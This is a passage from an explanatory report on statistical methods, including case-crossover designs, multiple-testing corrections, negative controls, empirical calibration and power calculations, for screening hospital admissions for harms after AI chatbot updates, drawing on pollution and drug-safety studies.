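| 4.0 | 30% | 5.9 | 12.7 | 5.9 |
| 1.0 | None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 30% | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Using a single control day also prevents the bias from long-running use, but usually makes the estimate less precise. Kubota and Kelly tested a third remedy, a weighting method. It estimates from the cases the odds that a case period would fall in a time of use if the drug had no effect, then uses those odds to weight each person's exposed and unexposed periods. With a single yes-or-no exposure, it gives the same estimate as Mantel-Haenszel. It is more useful when the analyst also has to adjust for another factor that changes over time. In one such simulation with a single control day, the Mantel-Haenszel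 method discarded 53 percent of the cases, while the weighting method kept them all.

Switching causes a separate bias that neither method removes. If a patient's follow-up ends when treatment stops, later events go unrecorded, so the study loses 30 percent of the cases in the denominator. Dividing 4 by 0.7 gives 5.7, close to the simulated 5.9. This bias can also make a harmless product look harmful, as the last row of the table shows. The case-time-control design removed the bias in the simulation. A study using one company's chatbot logs would have a similar problem if it lost track of patients who closed their accounts.

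In the extreme case, everyone who starts using a harmless chatbot keeps using it, so a person can go from unexposed to exposed but never back. All the informative cases are then exposed only in the case period, and the odds ratio is infinite. This can happen even when the total number of users is constant, if new users replace those who die or leave the study. Kubota and Kelly cite a simulation in which the case-time-control design removed this bias too, but Bots and colleagues don't consider that solution fully satisfactory.

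Long-running use can also bias the estimate downward. In *A novel weighting method to remove bias from within-subject exposure dependency*, Kubota, Kelly and colleagues (2021) describe a treatment cycle of two periods on and one period off. A true odds ratio of 4.0 appears as 3.2 with three control periods, but there is no bias with two, because the case period and its two control periods cover exactly one cycle. Analysts can detect the problem by comparing the estimates from the standard regression and the Mantel-Haenszel method. Kubota and Kelly advise against the standard regression if the estimates differ by more than a limit fixed in advance, such as 5 or 10 percent.

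When all users share a change, fixed strata prevent this problem for the same reason that they prevent overlap bias, no matter how many days the change lasts.

### Use that no log records

Exposure records may also have gaps, which are most harmful when they become more common just before the event. Many medical databases include outpatient prescriptions but not drugs given in hospital, so a patient who takes a drug on a ward appears not to be taking it. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Immeasurable Time Bias in Self-controlled Designs*, measured the resulting error in South Korea, where the national insurance data include both hospital and outpatient prescriptions. They studied patients aged 65 or over who took benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives, and compared the 30 days before a death or hip fracture with a 30-day period two months earlier. They then repeated the analysis without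 the hospital prescriptions.

| Event | Odds ratio with all prescriptions | Odds ratio with outpatient prescriptions only |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.44 (1.36 to 1.52) | 0.72 (0.67 to 0.78) |
| Hip fracture | 1.27 (1.12 to 1.44) | 1.21 (1.06 to 1.39) |

The missing prescriptions turned an apparent harm into an apparent benefit, and the confidence interval around this wrong estimate was narrow. Many patients spend time in hospital before they die. Jeong and colleagues counted 11,708 patients with a hospital stay in the final month and 6,828 with one in the earlier month. Leaving out hospital prescriptions therefore reduced recorded use much more in the final month (from 10,076 patients to 4,036) than in the earlier one (from 7,680 to 4,461). Hip fractures usually happen without warning, so in that analysis the missing prescriptions were spread more evenly across the periods compared.

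None of the remedies worked well. Adjusting for hospital stays made little difference. Excluding patients who had been in hospital showed some promise, but it removed about 70 percent of patients and may have left an unrepresentative group. Comparing the patients with people who were still alive, or who died later, didn't help, and gave odds ratios of 0.68 and 0.62 without hospital prescriptions.

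A chatbot log is misleading if people's unlogged use changes as they become ill. Someone who is growing paranoid might delete their history, switch to a rival product or borrow a relative's account. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 300 used a chatbot only in the week before admission, 200 only in an earlier week, 300 in both and 200 in neither. The true odds ratio is 300/200, or 1.5. If the log misses a quarter of the users in the final week and none in the earlier one, it shows 225 people with use only in the final week and 275 with use only in the earlier week, so the odds ratio falls to 0.82. If it instead misses a random quarter of the users in each week, the odds ratio is still 1.36. Analysts should therefore worry more about whether extra use is missing just before the event than about how much is missing overall.

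### The formal conditions

Shahn and colleagues turn the five usual conditions into mathematical assumptions and add some of their own. They imagine a series of trials, each of which randomly assigns the exposure to people at one moment and measures its immediate effect. They then prove that, in a large study, the case-crossover estimate approaches the rate ratio from such a trial multiplied by a bias term. The first four assumptions in this table are enough for that result, and the last three make the bias term close to 1:

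| Assumption | Needed to test whether there is any effect? |
|---|---|
| The recorded outcome is the one that follows from the exposure the person actually had | Yes |
| Nothing that changes over time affects both exposure and outcome | Yes |
| Earlier exposure has no direct effect on present risk | Holds automatically if there is no effect |
| The rate ratio is the same for everyone at all times | Holds automatically if there is no effect |
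| The event is rare in every group, including people in a temporary state of very high risk | No |
| No lasting trait predicts both a person's risk and the change in their exposure | Yes |
| There is no time trend in the exposure | Yes |

The new assumption, about rarity, fails if something that lasts from one period to the next, such as a blood clot, makes the event very likely for a short time. In one simulation, a coin flip decided whether a person was exposed each hour, and a clot had a 1 in 1,000 chance of forming in any hour. During that hour and the next, the clot gave an unexposed person a 45 percent chance per hour of a heart attack and an exposed person a 90 percent chance. The true ratio was 2, but comparing the hour of the attack with the hour before gave about 2.8.

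The cause is that a person must get through the control hour without a heart attack to have one in the next hour. Of those with a clot, 55 percent of the unexposed got through the first hour but only 10 percent of the exposed did. Patients whose attack came in the second hour were therefore mostly unexposed in the control hour, although the coin was fair. Adding the attacks in both hours gives the biased result:

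(0.90 + 0.90 × 0.55) / (0.45 + 0.45 × 0.10) = 2.8

With a weaker clot, which gave an unexposed person a 25 percent chance of an attack per hour, the estimate was about 2.3. When Shahn and colleagues divided the hours into seconds but kept everything else as similar as possible, the estimate was 1.84, below the true value. To have an attack in a given second, people now also had to get through the earlier seconds of that hour without one, and fewer exposed people did. The bias can be large and hard to predict, but only when the common cause is very strong. Few people face a risk this large from one day to the next, but someone in a suicidal crisis might.

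Effects that differ between people cause a further problem, because the estimate gives the most weight to groups whose chance of exposure is closest to 50 percent. In a numerical example, an exposure multiplied the risk by 10 in a group exposed half the time and by 2 in a group exposed 80 percent of the time. A trial would have found an average ratio of 4.67, but the case-crossover estimate was 5.5. Even a simple comparison of exposed and unexposed people, with no adjustment for group, came closer at 4.9. Similarly, a study of personal chatbot use would give occasional users more weight than people who use one nearly every day.

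These results explain why Shahn and colleagues consider the design safer for testing whether an effect exists than for estimating its size. But their proof applies only to studies that follow people until their first event and use only control periods before it. They leave designs with shared exposure and later control days to future work, so the proof doesn't extend to a time-stratified screen of AI updates.

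A similar bias can arise in such a screen. Suppose four Fridays would each have had 100 admissions, but an update causes 20 extra on the second, all of them people so ill that they would otherwise have been admitted on the third. The counts are then 100, 120, 80 and 100, and the estimate is 120 divided by the average of the other three, or about 1.29 instead of 1.20. This bias would not arise if the update had no effect, because it would bring no admissions forward.

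## How to test many outcome categories at once

The examples so far have tested one illness at a time, but a screen has to repeat the analysis for every kind of illness and injury that an AI change might cause. The best precedent is an air pollution study, *Short term exposure to fine particulate matter and hospital admission risks*, by Wei, Wang and colleagues (2019). (This is not the Wei team that studied venlafaxine.) They divided 95,277,169 hospital admissions from 2000 to 2012 into 214 disease groups and ran a separate time-stratified analysis for each. The patients were aged 65 or over and had Medicare, the US public insurance for older people.

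US hospitals had more than 15,000 codes for the main diagnosis. Wei and colleagues grouped them with the Clinical Classifications Software, a standard scheme that puts each code in one category. They kept only urgent admissions and dropped categories that were implausible at the patients' age, such as complications of pregnancy. As usual, the control days were the same weekday in the same calendar month as the admission. The exposure was the average level of fine particles in the patient's zip code on the day of admission and the day before, and the model adjusted for temperature and humidity.

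Admissions rose with pollution in 31 of the groups and fell in two, even after a strict correction for the number of tests. These are some of the results:

| Disease group | Change in admissions per extra microgram of particles per cubic metre | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.14% | 0.10% to 0.17% |
| Septicaemia (blood poisoning) | 0.15% | 0.11% to 0.20% |
| Fluid and electrolyte disorders | 0.24% | 0.18% to 0.29% |
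| Acute kidney failure | 0.23% | 0.17% to 0.30% |
| Injury and poisoning | −0.01% | −0.03% to 0.02% |
| Influenza | −0.41% | −0.67% to −0.15% |

Earlier studies had linked heart failure to pollution, but hardly any had looked at septicaemia, fluid disorders or kidney failure. By the study's estimates, each extra microgram added 3,642 admissions a year for the known diseases and 2,050 for the newly identified ones. A study limited to the known diseases would have missed more than a third of these admissions, which is a good reason to screen widely.

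Injury and poisoning was a negative control, an outcome that pollution should not affect. If some calendar pattern had raised all kinds of admissions on polluted days, injuries would probably have risen too.

The influenza result is a reason for caution, because dirty air is unlikely to protect anyone from influenza. Wei and colleagues suggest that pollution might kill people or put them in hospital with something else first, leaving fewer at risk. This can't explain much, because even for heart failure, which had the largest absolute increase, an extra microgram added only 0.68 admissions a day per 10 million people. They also suggest, more plausibly, that influenza patients develop a complication, such as pneumonia, which then becomes the main diagnosis. Influenza waves, which grow quickly within a month, may also have happened to peak when the air was cleaner. Whatever the reason, the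 association passed a strict significance test, and an error of the same size in the other direction would have looked like a harm.

Mixed results across outcome categories are not unusual. In England, *Extreme heat and cause-specific risk of hospital admission in the adult population* found 37 percent more admissions for acute kidney failure in extreme heat but fewer for many cardiovascular causes.

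### What an AI screen would lack

Wei and colleagues had many comparisons because particle pollution in each zip code rose by more than one microgram on over 122 days a year, or almost 1,600 times in 13 years. The rises also came on different days in different places. A local outbreak or a hospital strike would have coincided with a rise in some zip codes and a fall in others, so the effects of most such events would have averaged out.

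An AI update arrives once, on roughly the same date everywhere, so all 214 estimates would depend on the same few days.

### Choosing the categories

An AI screen could start from the same software but would need its own selection of outcome categories. Pregnancy complications should be included again, because chatbot users can be any age and bad advice could harm a pregnant woman. Restricting the data to urgent admissions still makes sense.

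The case-crossover design needs outcomes that begin suddenly, such as strokes, fractures, asthma attacks, poisonings and diabetic emergencies. Cancer, dementia and arthritis develop too slowly. *Systematic assessment of pharmaceutical prescriptions in association with cancer risk* did adapt the design to cancer, by comparing drug use in the final year before diagnosis with use in the year before that. A year of chatbot use would span many model versions, so the same approach would reveal little about any one version.

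A second large pollution screen shows what can happen when slow-developing diseases are included. In *Ambient air pollution and cause-specific risk of hospital admission in China*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2020) analysed 117 million admissions in 252 cities, using time series models instead of a case-crossover design. For each extra 10 micrograms of particles, same-day admissions rose by 0.37 percent for breast cancer, 0.29 percent for lung cancer and 0.11 percent for maintenance chemotherapy or radiotherapy. Tumours take years to grow, so the day's pollution can at most have changed when patients came in. Gu and colleagues couldn't separate planned admissions from urgent ones. They expected this to matter little because Chinese hospitals mostly admit people without appointments, but chemotherapy is usually planned.

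The analyst must also choose between broad and narrow categories. Suppose that a broad category contains ten equally common diagnoses and an update raises one of them by 30 percent. The broad category rises by only 3 percent, which is easy to miss. If the update instead raises all ten by 3 percent, the increase may be too small to detect in any narrow category, but it is easier to detect in the broad one, which has ten times as many cases. Gu and colleagues warn that coding errors are more likely in narrow categories. A broad category also avoids false signals when doctors merely switch between related diagnoses, as they might after publicity about chatbots and delusions.

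Gu and colleagues used 14 broad categories and 188 narrow ones, and Wei and colleagues repeated their analysis with 122 broader groups. Using two levels is reasonable if the analyst names the main one in advance. Otherwise the analyst may be tempted to report whichever level shows the larger effect.

Medical codes mostly group illnesses by organ, but harm from AI may not fall neatly into those groups. If a chatbot became worse at recognising emergencies, the extra cases might include diabetic ketoacidosis, respiratory failure and appendicitis, which are in three different chapters of the coding system. An analyst could add a category for conditions in which a day's delay is dangerous, provided that a doctor draws up the list before anyone sees the data.

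### False signals from chance

Analysts usually call a result significant if its P value, the probability of an association at least this strong if the exposure has no effect, is below 0.05. If the exposure affects none of the outcomes, an analyst who runs 214 tests should expect 214 × 0.05 = 10.7 significant results. About half would look like harms and half like benefits.

The Bonferroni correction, which Wei and colleagues used, divides the 5 percent significance threshold by the number of tests. With 214 tests, each category needs a P value below 0.05/214, or about 0.00023. This keeps the chance of even one false signal in the whole screen to 5 percent or less, but it makes real harms harder to detect. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may have been too conservative.

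Gu and colleagues instead controlled the false discovery rate, which is the average share of signals that are false. They used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which ranks the P values from smallest to largest and gives each rank its own limit: the rank times 0.05, divided by the number of tests. The analyst finds the last category whose P value is within its limit and counts it and every category above it as signals. Here is an invented screen of ten categories:

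| Rank | Category | P value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diabetic emergencies | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | Self-poisoning | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | Psychosis | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | Asthma | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | Kidney failure | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 to 10 | Five others | above 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.030 to 0.050 |

Without correction there are five signals. Bonferroni leaves two, and Benjamini-Hochberg leaves four. Benjamini-Hochberg includes psychosis, even though its p-value is slightly above its own limit, because asthma has a larger p-value that is within its limit.

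When Wei and colleagues switched to false discovery rate control as a check, stroke and asthma also became significant. Other evidence links both to pollution, so the stricter method had probably missed real harms. In the Chinese screen, 35 narrow categories rose significantly with particle levels whether or not the model adjusted for ozone. If false discovery rate control works as intended, only about two of these associations should be false.

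Some researchers don't correct for multiple testing at all. *Identification of Drug–Cancer Associations* tested 13,577 pairs of drugs and cancers, of which about 680 would be positive by chance, and accepted many false leads to reduce the risk of missing a drug that causes cancer. That works if someone has time to check hundreds of leads. For AI updates, false discovery rate control seems the better compromise. Some false signals are tolerable because a signal only starts an investigation, but each investigation costs money and may alarm the public.

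### Scanning a tree of diagnoses

With tree-based scanning, the analyst doesn't have to choose between broad and narrow categories. The statistician Martin Kulldorff and colleagues proposed it in 2003, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration use it to look for unexpected reactions to drugs and vaccines, according to *Applying prospective tree-temporal scan statistics to genomic surveillance data*. The analyst arranges the diagnoses in a tree, and the software tests every leaf and branch for an excess of cases. In *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data*, for example, paralytic ileus, a stoppage of the bowel, is a leaf, and diseases of the digestive system are one of the largest branches.

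Suppose that an update was in service on one of four Fridays, and that a branch for diabetic emergencies has four leaves with 200 admissions each. If the update has no effect, 50 admissions in each leaf should fall on the exposed Friday. Instead there are 64. For each leaf or branch, the software calculates a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how badly the "no effect" assumption fits:

*c* × ln(*c*/*e*) + (*n* − *c*) × ln((*n* − *c*)/(*n* − *e*))

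Here *n* is the total number of admissions, *c* is the number on the exposed day and *e* is the number expected on that day. The result is 2.5 for each leaf and 9.9 for the whole branch, which has 256 admissions on the exposed day compared with 200 expected.

To correct for multiple testing, the software simulates thousands of data sets in which nothing is wrong and records the largest ratio in each. In a tree with 250 leaves and branches, the largest ratio exceeds about 6.3 in at most one simulation in 20. The branch's ratio is above that threshold, so the branch is a signal. Each leaf alone has a P value of about 0.01, so none would pass Bonferroni in a screen of 214 categories, and four such values would not pass Benjamini-Hochberg either. Branches overlap with their own leaves, so the tests are partly redundant. The simulations account for this redundancy, which Bonferroni ignores.

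*Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies that used TreeScan. Of the 16 on vaccines, 11 used a version that also searches for the time after vaccination when cases cluster, with each person as their own control. This would help when nobody knows how quickly a harm appears. However, *Active surveillance for adverse events of influenza vaccine safety* explains that this version assumes cases will be spread evenly over time if the vaccine is harmless. Weekends and holidays roughly even out when people get vaccinated on different dates, but users get an AI update together, so an analyst would have to calculate the expected numbers from matching weekdays, as in the example.

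Li and colleagues also describe a tree scan for matched case-control data, one form of which uses a test from conditional logistic regression. It would be a natural starting point for a case-crossover screen with individual records. They point out that tree scans, like other data-mining methods, are vulnerable to confounding.

### When one mistake moves dozens of categories

All these corrections assume that each test is valid. Suppose that an update was in service on one Monday and that one of the three control Mondays was a public holiday, but the analyst entered the holiday under the wrong date. For each of dozens of illnesses, hospitals normally admit 1,000 people on a Monday but only 600 on the holiday. The control days then average 867 admissions, so a harmless update appears to have a rate ratio of 1,000/867, or 1.15. The P value in each of these categories is about 0.0001, which remains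 significant after the Bonferroni correction.

False discovery rate control makes this worse because false signals make it easier for other categories to qualify. If the holiday produces 60 false signals among 214 categories, the p-value limit for the category ranked 61st is 61 × 0.05/214, or 0.014, which is 61 times the Bonferroni limit. A tree scan adds up the errors along each branch, so the broadest categories give the strongest signals.

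Weather can have a similar effect. *Heat Waves and Adverse Health Events Among Dually Eligible Individuals* cites an earlier study in which Medicare admissions for fluid disorders, septicaemia, kidney failure and urinary infections all rose during heat waves. Wei and colleagues list the same four among the effects of pollution they newly identified. Their results held when they extended their temperature adjustment to the previous six days, so heat is probably not the explanation. But an analyst who saw these four rise after an AI update should check the weather before attributing the rise to the model.

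In the Chinese screen, ozone appeared to reduce admissions for respiratory disease when the model's curve for time was not flexible enough. With a more flexible curve, the association was positive. Adjusting the P values would not have corrected the direction of the first estimate.

The number of categories that change helps identify the cause. Bad advice about insulin should increase a few related diagnoses. If sprains, gallstones and kidney failure all rise by 15 percent on the same Monday, a calendar effect is a much more likely cause than the deployment.

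### Negative control outcomes

In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) set out two conditions for a negative control outcome. The exposure must not cause it, and it must share the sources of bias that affect the outcome of interest. An outcome that meets only the first condition can show no association even when the results for the outcome of interest are badly biased.

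Injury worked as a control for pollution but fails the first condition for AI. People suspect chatbots of encouraging self-harm, and the category "injury and poisoning" includes self-inflicted injuries and overdoses. The category also includes crashes. Driving software is suspected of causing these, and a chatbot that keeps people up at night might cause them too. Two of the eight controls Gu and colleagues used, poisoning by psychiatric drugs and poisoning by other medicines, are among the first outcomes an AI screen should test.

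Replacements are hard to find because a chatbot can influence whether people go to hospital. For example, it can advise someone with a sprained ankle to have an X-ray, even though it didn't cause the sprain. Birth injuries, another of Gu and colleagues' controls, are less open to this problem because they don't depend on anyone's decision to seek care. But for the same reason, they would not reveal bias from people putting off hospital visits until after a holiday. The outcomes least affected by chatbots also tend to be least affected by the biases a control should detect.

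Cancer develops too slowly to test as a harm, but cancer admissions could be a useful control. An update can't cause a tumour within a week, so a rise in urgent cancer admissions would suggest a problem with the calendar or the records. An analyst should use several controls of different kinds and look at the pattern across them.

Bots and colleagues advise deciding in advance what counts as a null result. A control with a rate ratio of 1.02 and an interval from 0.80 to 1.30 does not rule out bias large enough to produce a signal of 1.15. Even precise controls may not detect every bias. All eight of Gu and colleagues' controls showed no association with pollution, but pollution was associated with chemotherapy in the same models.

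### Placebo dates

Another check is to rerun the whole screen on the same outcomes with a placebo date, pretending that the update was released on a day when nothing happened. Any apparent effect of that date must come from chance or bias. Braeye and Hens used similar logic when they gave imaginary patients random dates and compared them with real weather.

Suppose the analyst repeats the screen for 99 placebo dates. If the real date has a higher rate ratio for self-poisoning than all of them, the P value for that category is 1/100. This P value already accounts for daily shocks and overdispersion, because they affect the placebo dates too. But it is far above the Bonferroni limit of 0.00023. Reaching that limit would require almost 4,300 placebo dates, or nearly 12 years of data even with a new placebo date every day.

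A better method is to record only the strongest signal from each placebo screen. If the strongest signal on the real date exceeds the strongest on all 99 placebo dates, the P value for the whole screen is 1/100, with no need to correct for the number of categories. This method also accounts for correlated categories, because they were correlated on the placebo dates too. The analyst can also compare the number of signals on the real date with the number on each placebo date. If a typical placebo date produces 12 signals, 14 after an update are not alarming.

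Placebo dates should match the real one in weekday, season and distance from holidays, and they should be free of AI changes. Dates without AI changes are hard to find in recent years. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI changed or withdrew several models within about two weeks. Dates before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 avoid this problem, but the pandemic disrupted hospital admissions in 2020 and 2021, and older records may have been coded differently. Placebo dates also can't show the effect of a one-time event, such as a celebrity's suicide in the week of the update.

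### Empirical calibration

With enough negative controls, an analyst can measure the bias and adjust the results for it. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, used 93 control outcomes, including bruised toes and hepatitis C, in a study of the 2009 swine flu vaccine. The vaccine causes none of them, so each true rate ratio should be 1. The method, called empirical calibration, fits a normal distribution to the errors in the controls' log rate ratios after allowing for chance. Its mean, μ, is the average bias, and its standard deviation, σ, shows how much the bias varies between outcomes. For a new outcome with log rate ratio *b* and standard error *s*, the calibrated test statistic is:

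*z* = (*b* − μ) / √(σ² + *s*²)

Suppose self-poisoning has a rate ratio of 1.20, so *b* is 0.182, with a standard error *s* of 0.04. The ordinary *z* is 0.182/0.04 = 4.6, which would pass any of the corrections above. Now suppose the controls have an average rate ratio of about 1.04, so μ is 0.04, and σ is 0.05. The calibrated *z* is 0.142/0.064 = 2.2, and the one-sided P value is about 0.013. The signal is still interesting but no longer passes Bonferroni. Even with unlimited patients, *s* would shrink to zero and the calibrated *z* would be only 2.8.

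Studies that use each person as their own control still need calibration. *Risk of aortic aneurysm and dissection following exposure to fluoroquinolones* applied a self-controlled design to 38 drugs with no known effect on the aorta and used the results to calibrate its P values for antibiotics. If harmless drugs in such a study had an average rate ratio of 1.25, an antibiotic with the same ratio would be no more suspicious than they were.

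Calibration assumes that the bias in the new outcome comes from the same distribution as the bias in the controls. Schuemie and colleagues call this "a leap of faith", though they think it a smaller one than assuming no bias at all. In an AI screen, bias from a holiday that affects all kinds of admission should show up in the controls, but bias from news coverage that sends more people to psychiatrists would not, because the coverage has no effect on control outcomes such as bruised toes. Calibration would then barely reduce the false psychiatric signal and might give the analyst too much confidence in it.

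Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego (2022), in *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, tested a related method for confidence intervals in simulations of 50,000 people. In most scenarios, the calibrated intervals contained the true effect more often, but the method did not consistently move the estimate closer to the truth. It worked best against unmeasured confounding and depended heavily on suitable controls. An analyst should therefore use calibration mainly to represent uncertainty more accurately.

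Negative controls can also serve as a pass-fail test of the whole study. *Objective study validity diagnostics* recommends checking the size of the errors against requirements set beforehand. For an AI screen, the rule might be to report no signals for an update if the controls' average rate ratio is above 1.05 or below 0.95. The analyst should publish this rule before looking at the data, because it would be uncomfortable to follow after months of work.

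### Repeated looks at the data

A health agency would want to check for harm every week or month as records arrive. Each check is another chance for a false signal. If an analyst tests one harmless exposure at the 5 percent level after each tenth of the data arrives, the chance of at least one significant result is about 19 percent.

The usual remedy in vaccine safety is the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. Before monitoring starts, the analyst fixes the number of looks and estimates how many events each will add. The analyst then simulates the whole series many times with no true effect and records the largest log-likelihood ratio in each simulation. The threshold is the value that this largest ratio exceeds in only 5 percent of simulations. During monitoring, the analyst calculates the ratio from the real data at each look and declares a signal the first time it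 exceeds the threshold.

Schuemie and colleagues tried this with nine monthly looks at the swine flu vaccine. They compared vaccinated people with patients from the previous year and, separately, with themselves at other times. The table shows the percentage of the 93 control outcomes that produced a false signal:

| Adjustment | Compared with patients from the previous year | Compared with themselves |
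|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| MaxSPRT only | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Calibration only | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

In the comparison with the previous year, bias raised the error rate more than repeated testing did, and only the two corrections together brought it close to 5 percent. The self-controlled comparison did well without any correction. However, the percentages in that column represent only two to five outcomes, each with an average of about 12 cases in the weeks after vaccination. A modest bias would rarely produce a significant result with so few cases, but it would in a national screen with thousands of cases per category.

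People received the vaccine over many months, so each look added newly exposed people. A withdrawn AI update adds no exposed days after it ends, so later looks add only control days and late records and are much less useful. The analyst could avoid most of the problem with repeated looks by running the screen once, when the stratum is complete and the hospitals have sent their records. Looking earlier would be justified if people might still be in danger, but the analyst would have to plan those looks and set the threshold to account for them.

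The number of updates matters more in the long run. An agency that screened one update a month for 214 categories would run 2,568 tests a year and, testing at the 5 percent level without correction, should expect about 128 false signals. With a separate Bonferroni correction for each update, it should expect at most 0.6 a year, or about one every 20 months. To keep the chance of any false signal in a year to 5 percent, it would have to divide 0.05 by 2,568, which gives a p-value threshold of about 0.00002 for each test.

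## How large a harm would have to be for the screen to see it

A strict significance threshold reduces false signals but also makes small harms harder to detect. Before running a screen, the analyst should therefore calculate its power, the probability of detecting a real harm of a given size. The calculation requires only the number of events per day, the number of exposed and control days, and the number of outcome categories.

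### The calculation for one update

Suppose an update is in service for four days, each with three control days in its stratum, and that the usual number of events is the same every day. The standard error of the log rate ratio is approximately:

√(1/events on exposed days + 1/events on control days)

The screen covers 214 categories with a Bonferroni correction, and the analyst wants 80 percent power. For a category with 100 events a day, the steps are:

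- If the update has no effect, there are about 400 events on the exposed days and 1,200 on the control days. The standard error is √(1/400 + 1/1,200) = 0.058.
- To reach a P value of 0.05/214, the estimated log rate ratio must be at least 3.68 standard errors from zero.
- Estimates vary by chance around the true value. For 80 percent of them to pass the threshold, the true log rate ratio must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, which makes 4.52 in total.
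- 4.52 × 0.058 = 0.26, and exp(0.26) is a rate ratio of 1.30.

| Events a day | Standard error | Smallest detectable rate ratio | Extra events in four days at that ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.183 | 2.3 | about 50 |
| 100 | 0.058 | 1.30 | about 120 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 1.09 | about 340 |

The ratio in the top row is slightly too high. A ratio that large adds many events on the exposed days, which reduces the standard error, so a more exact calculation gives about 2.0. The approximation is close in the other two rows.

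The Medicare study of air pollution recorded an average of about 94 admissions a day per disease group, across 214 groups. Even in a national database of older Americans, a typical category would therefore fall near the middle row. The last column shows that detecting an increase in a common illness takes a smaller relative increase but more additional patients.

Armstrong, Gasparrini and colleagues give a more general formula in *Sample size issues in time series regressions of counts on environmental exposures* (2020). The standard error is 1 divided by the product of the square root of the total number of events and the standard deviation of the exposure after allowing for season and other adjustments. With one exposed day in four, that standard deviation is 0.433, so 1,600 events again give a standard error of 0.058. Armstrong and colleagues see no reason the formula shouldn't apply to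 case-crossover studies with fixed strata. In data on heat and deaths from 51 Spanish cities, the formula's results differed from the actual standard errors by about 4 percent on average. When they estimated the inputs from the first year of data, as a planner would, the average error was about 16 percent.

### Why more patients eventually stop helping

By this formula, ten days with 1,000 deaths a day are as informative as 1,000 days with ten deaths a day. Armstrong and colleagues warn that the short series is more open to bias. A study of a four-day update is also more open to bias, for the same reason.

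Overdispersion, the extra variation in daily counts, also raises the smallest detectable ratio. With as much of it as in the London deaths, the limit at 100 events a day rises from 1.30 to 1.36. Because common diagnoses are affected most, it is better to model the daily shocks directly. If they have a standard deviation of σ on the log scale and there are *N* events a day, the standard error for four exposed and 12 control days is approximately:

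√((1/*N* + σ²) × (1/4 + 1/12))

As *N* grows, 1/*N* disappears but σ² remains. Perreault and colleagues estimated σ for hospital admissions among people aged 36 to 70 in Toronto. It was 0.12 with public holidays in the data and 0.04 without them, or daily shocks of roughly 12 and 4 percent. Applying those values to the same screen gives these smallest detectable ratios:

| Events a day | No daily shocks | Shocks of 4% | Shocks of 12% |
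|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.30 | 1.32 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.09 | 1.14 | 1.38 |
| 10,000 | 1.03 | 1.11 | 1.37 |

With shocks of 4 percent, the screen could not detect a ratio below about 1.11 from a single four-day update, however many patients it included. This floor is only rough, because local shocks would partly average out across a country, while a single diagnosis may vary more from day to day than all admissions together. The right-hand column mainly shows what an analyst loses by ignoring holidays.

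### Dilution by people who were not exposed

All these ratios are for the whole population, and most of its members may not have used the system while the update was in service. The formula for an incomplete rollout applies here too. If a share *p* of the usual events occurs among exposed people, and RR is the rate ratio among them, the population's rate ratio is:

1 + *p* × (RR − 1)

Suppose exposed people normally account for 10 of every 100 admissions, and the update multiplies their risk by four. Those 10 admissions become 40, the other 90 stay the same, and the total is 130. A fourfold risk among exposed people therefore appears as a population ratio of 1.30, which the screen can only just detect at 100 events a day.

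| Share of usual events among exposed people | Ratio needed among them for a population ratio of 1.30 | Ratio needed for 1.14 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 4% | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 31 | 15 |

The share *p* is a share of events, not people. If 10 percent of a population uses a chatbot but users have half the usual risk of a hip fracture because they are younger, they account for about 5 percent of the fractures. If users are more prone to an illness than other people, *p* is higher than their share of the population.

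### What surveys suggest about exposure

Recent surveys give high figures for AI use, but most count anyone who has ever used a chatbot for some purpose. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that in June 2026, 34 percent of US adults said they used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. Only 15 percent used them to help decide whether to see a doctor, the use where bad advice about an emergency would do most damage. A poll by KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, found that 32 percent had sought health advice from AI in the past year, including 16 percent who had sought it about their mental health.

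A four-day update affects only people who use the system during those four days, though they may act on its answers later. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* reports that 29 percent of US adults ask chatbots for health advice at least monthly. If each of them asked one question a month, on a random day, about 4 percent of adults would ask one in any four-day period. The share among emergency patients could be much higher, because people ask more questions when they feel ill.

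For chatbot use of any kind, *p* could be larger. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about a quarter of US adults use a chatbot daily and 44 percent use ChatGPT at least sometimes. But many of them use chatbots for work or to look things up, and an update that changed how the model responds to despair might not affect them at all.

Use for emotional support is less common, at one in ten US adults according to Gottfried and colleagues. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that 33 percent of 2,028 people surveyed in the UK had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, but only 8 percent did so weekly and 4 percent daily. The gap between occasional and regular use is proportionally larger among young people. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain,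 Cantor and colleagues (2026) found that about 19 percent of respondents aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, but their figures imply that only about 3 percent of the whole age group did so at least weekly.

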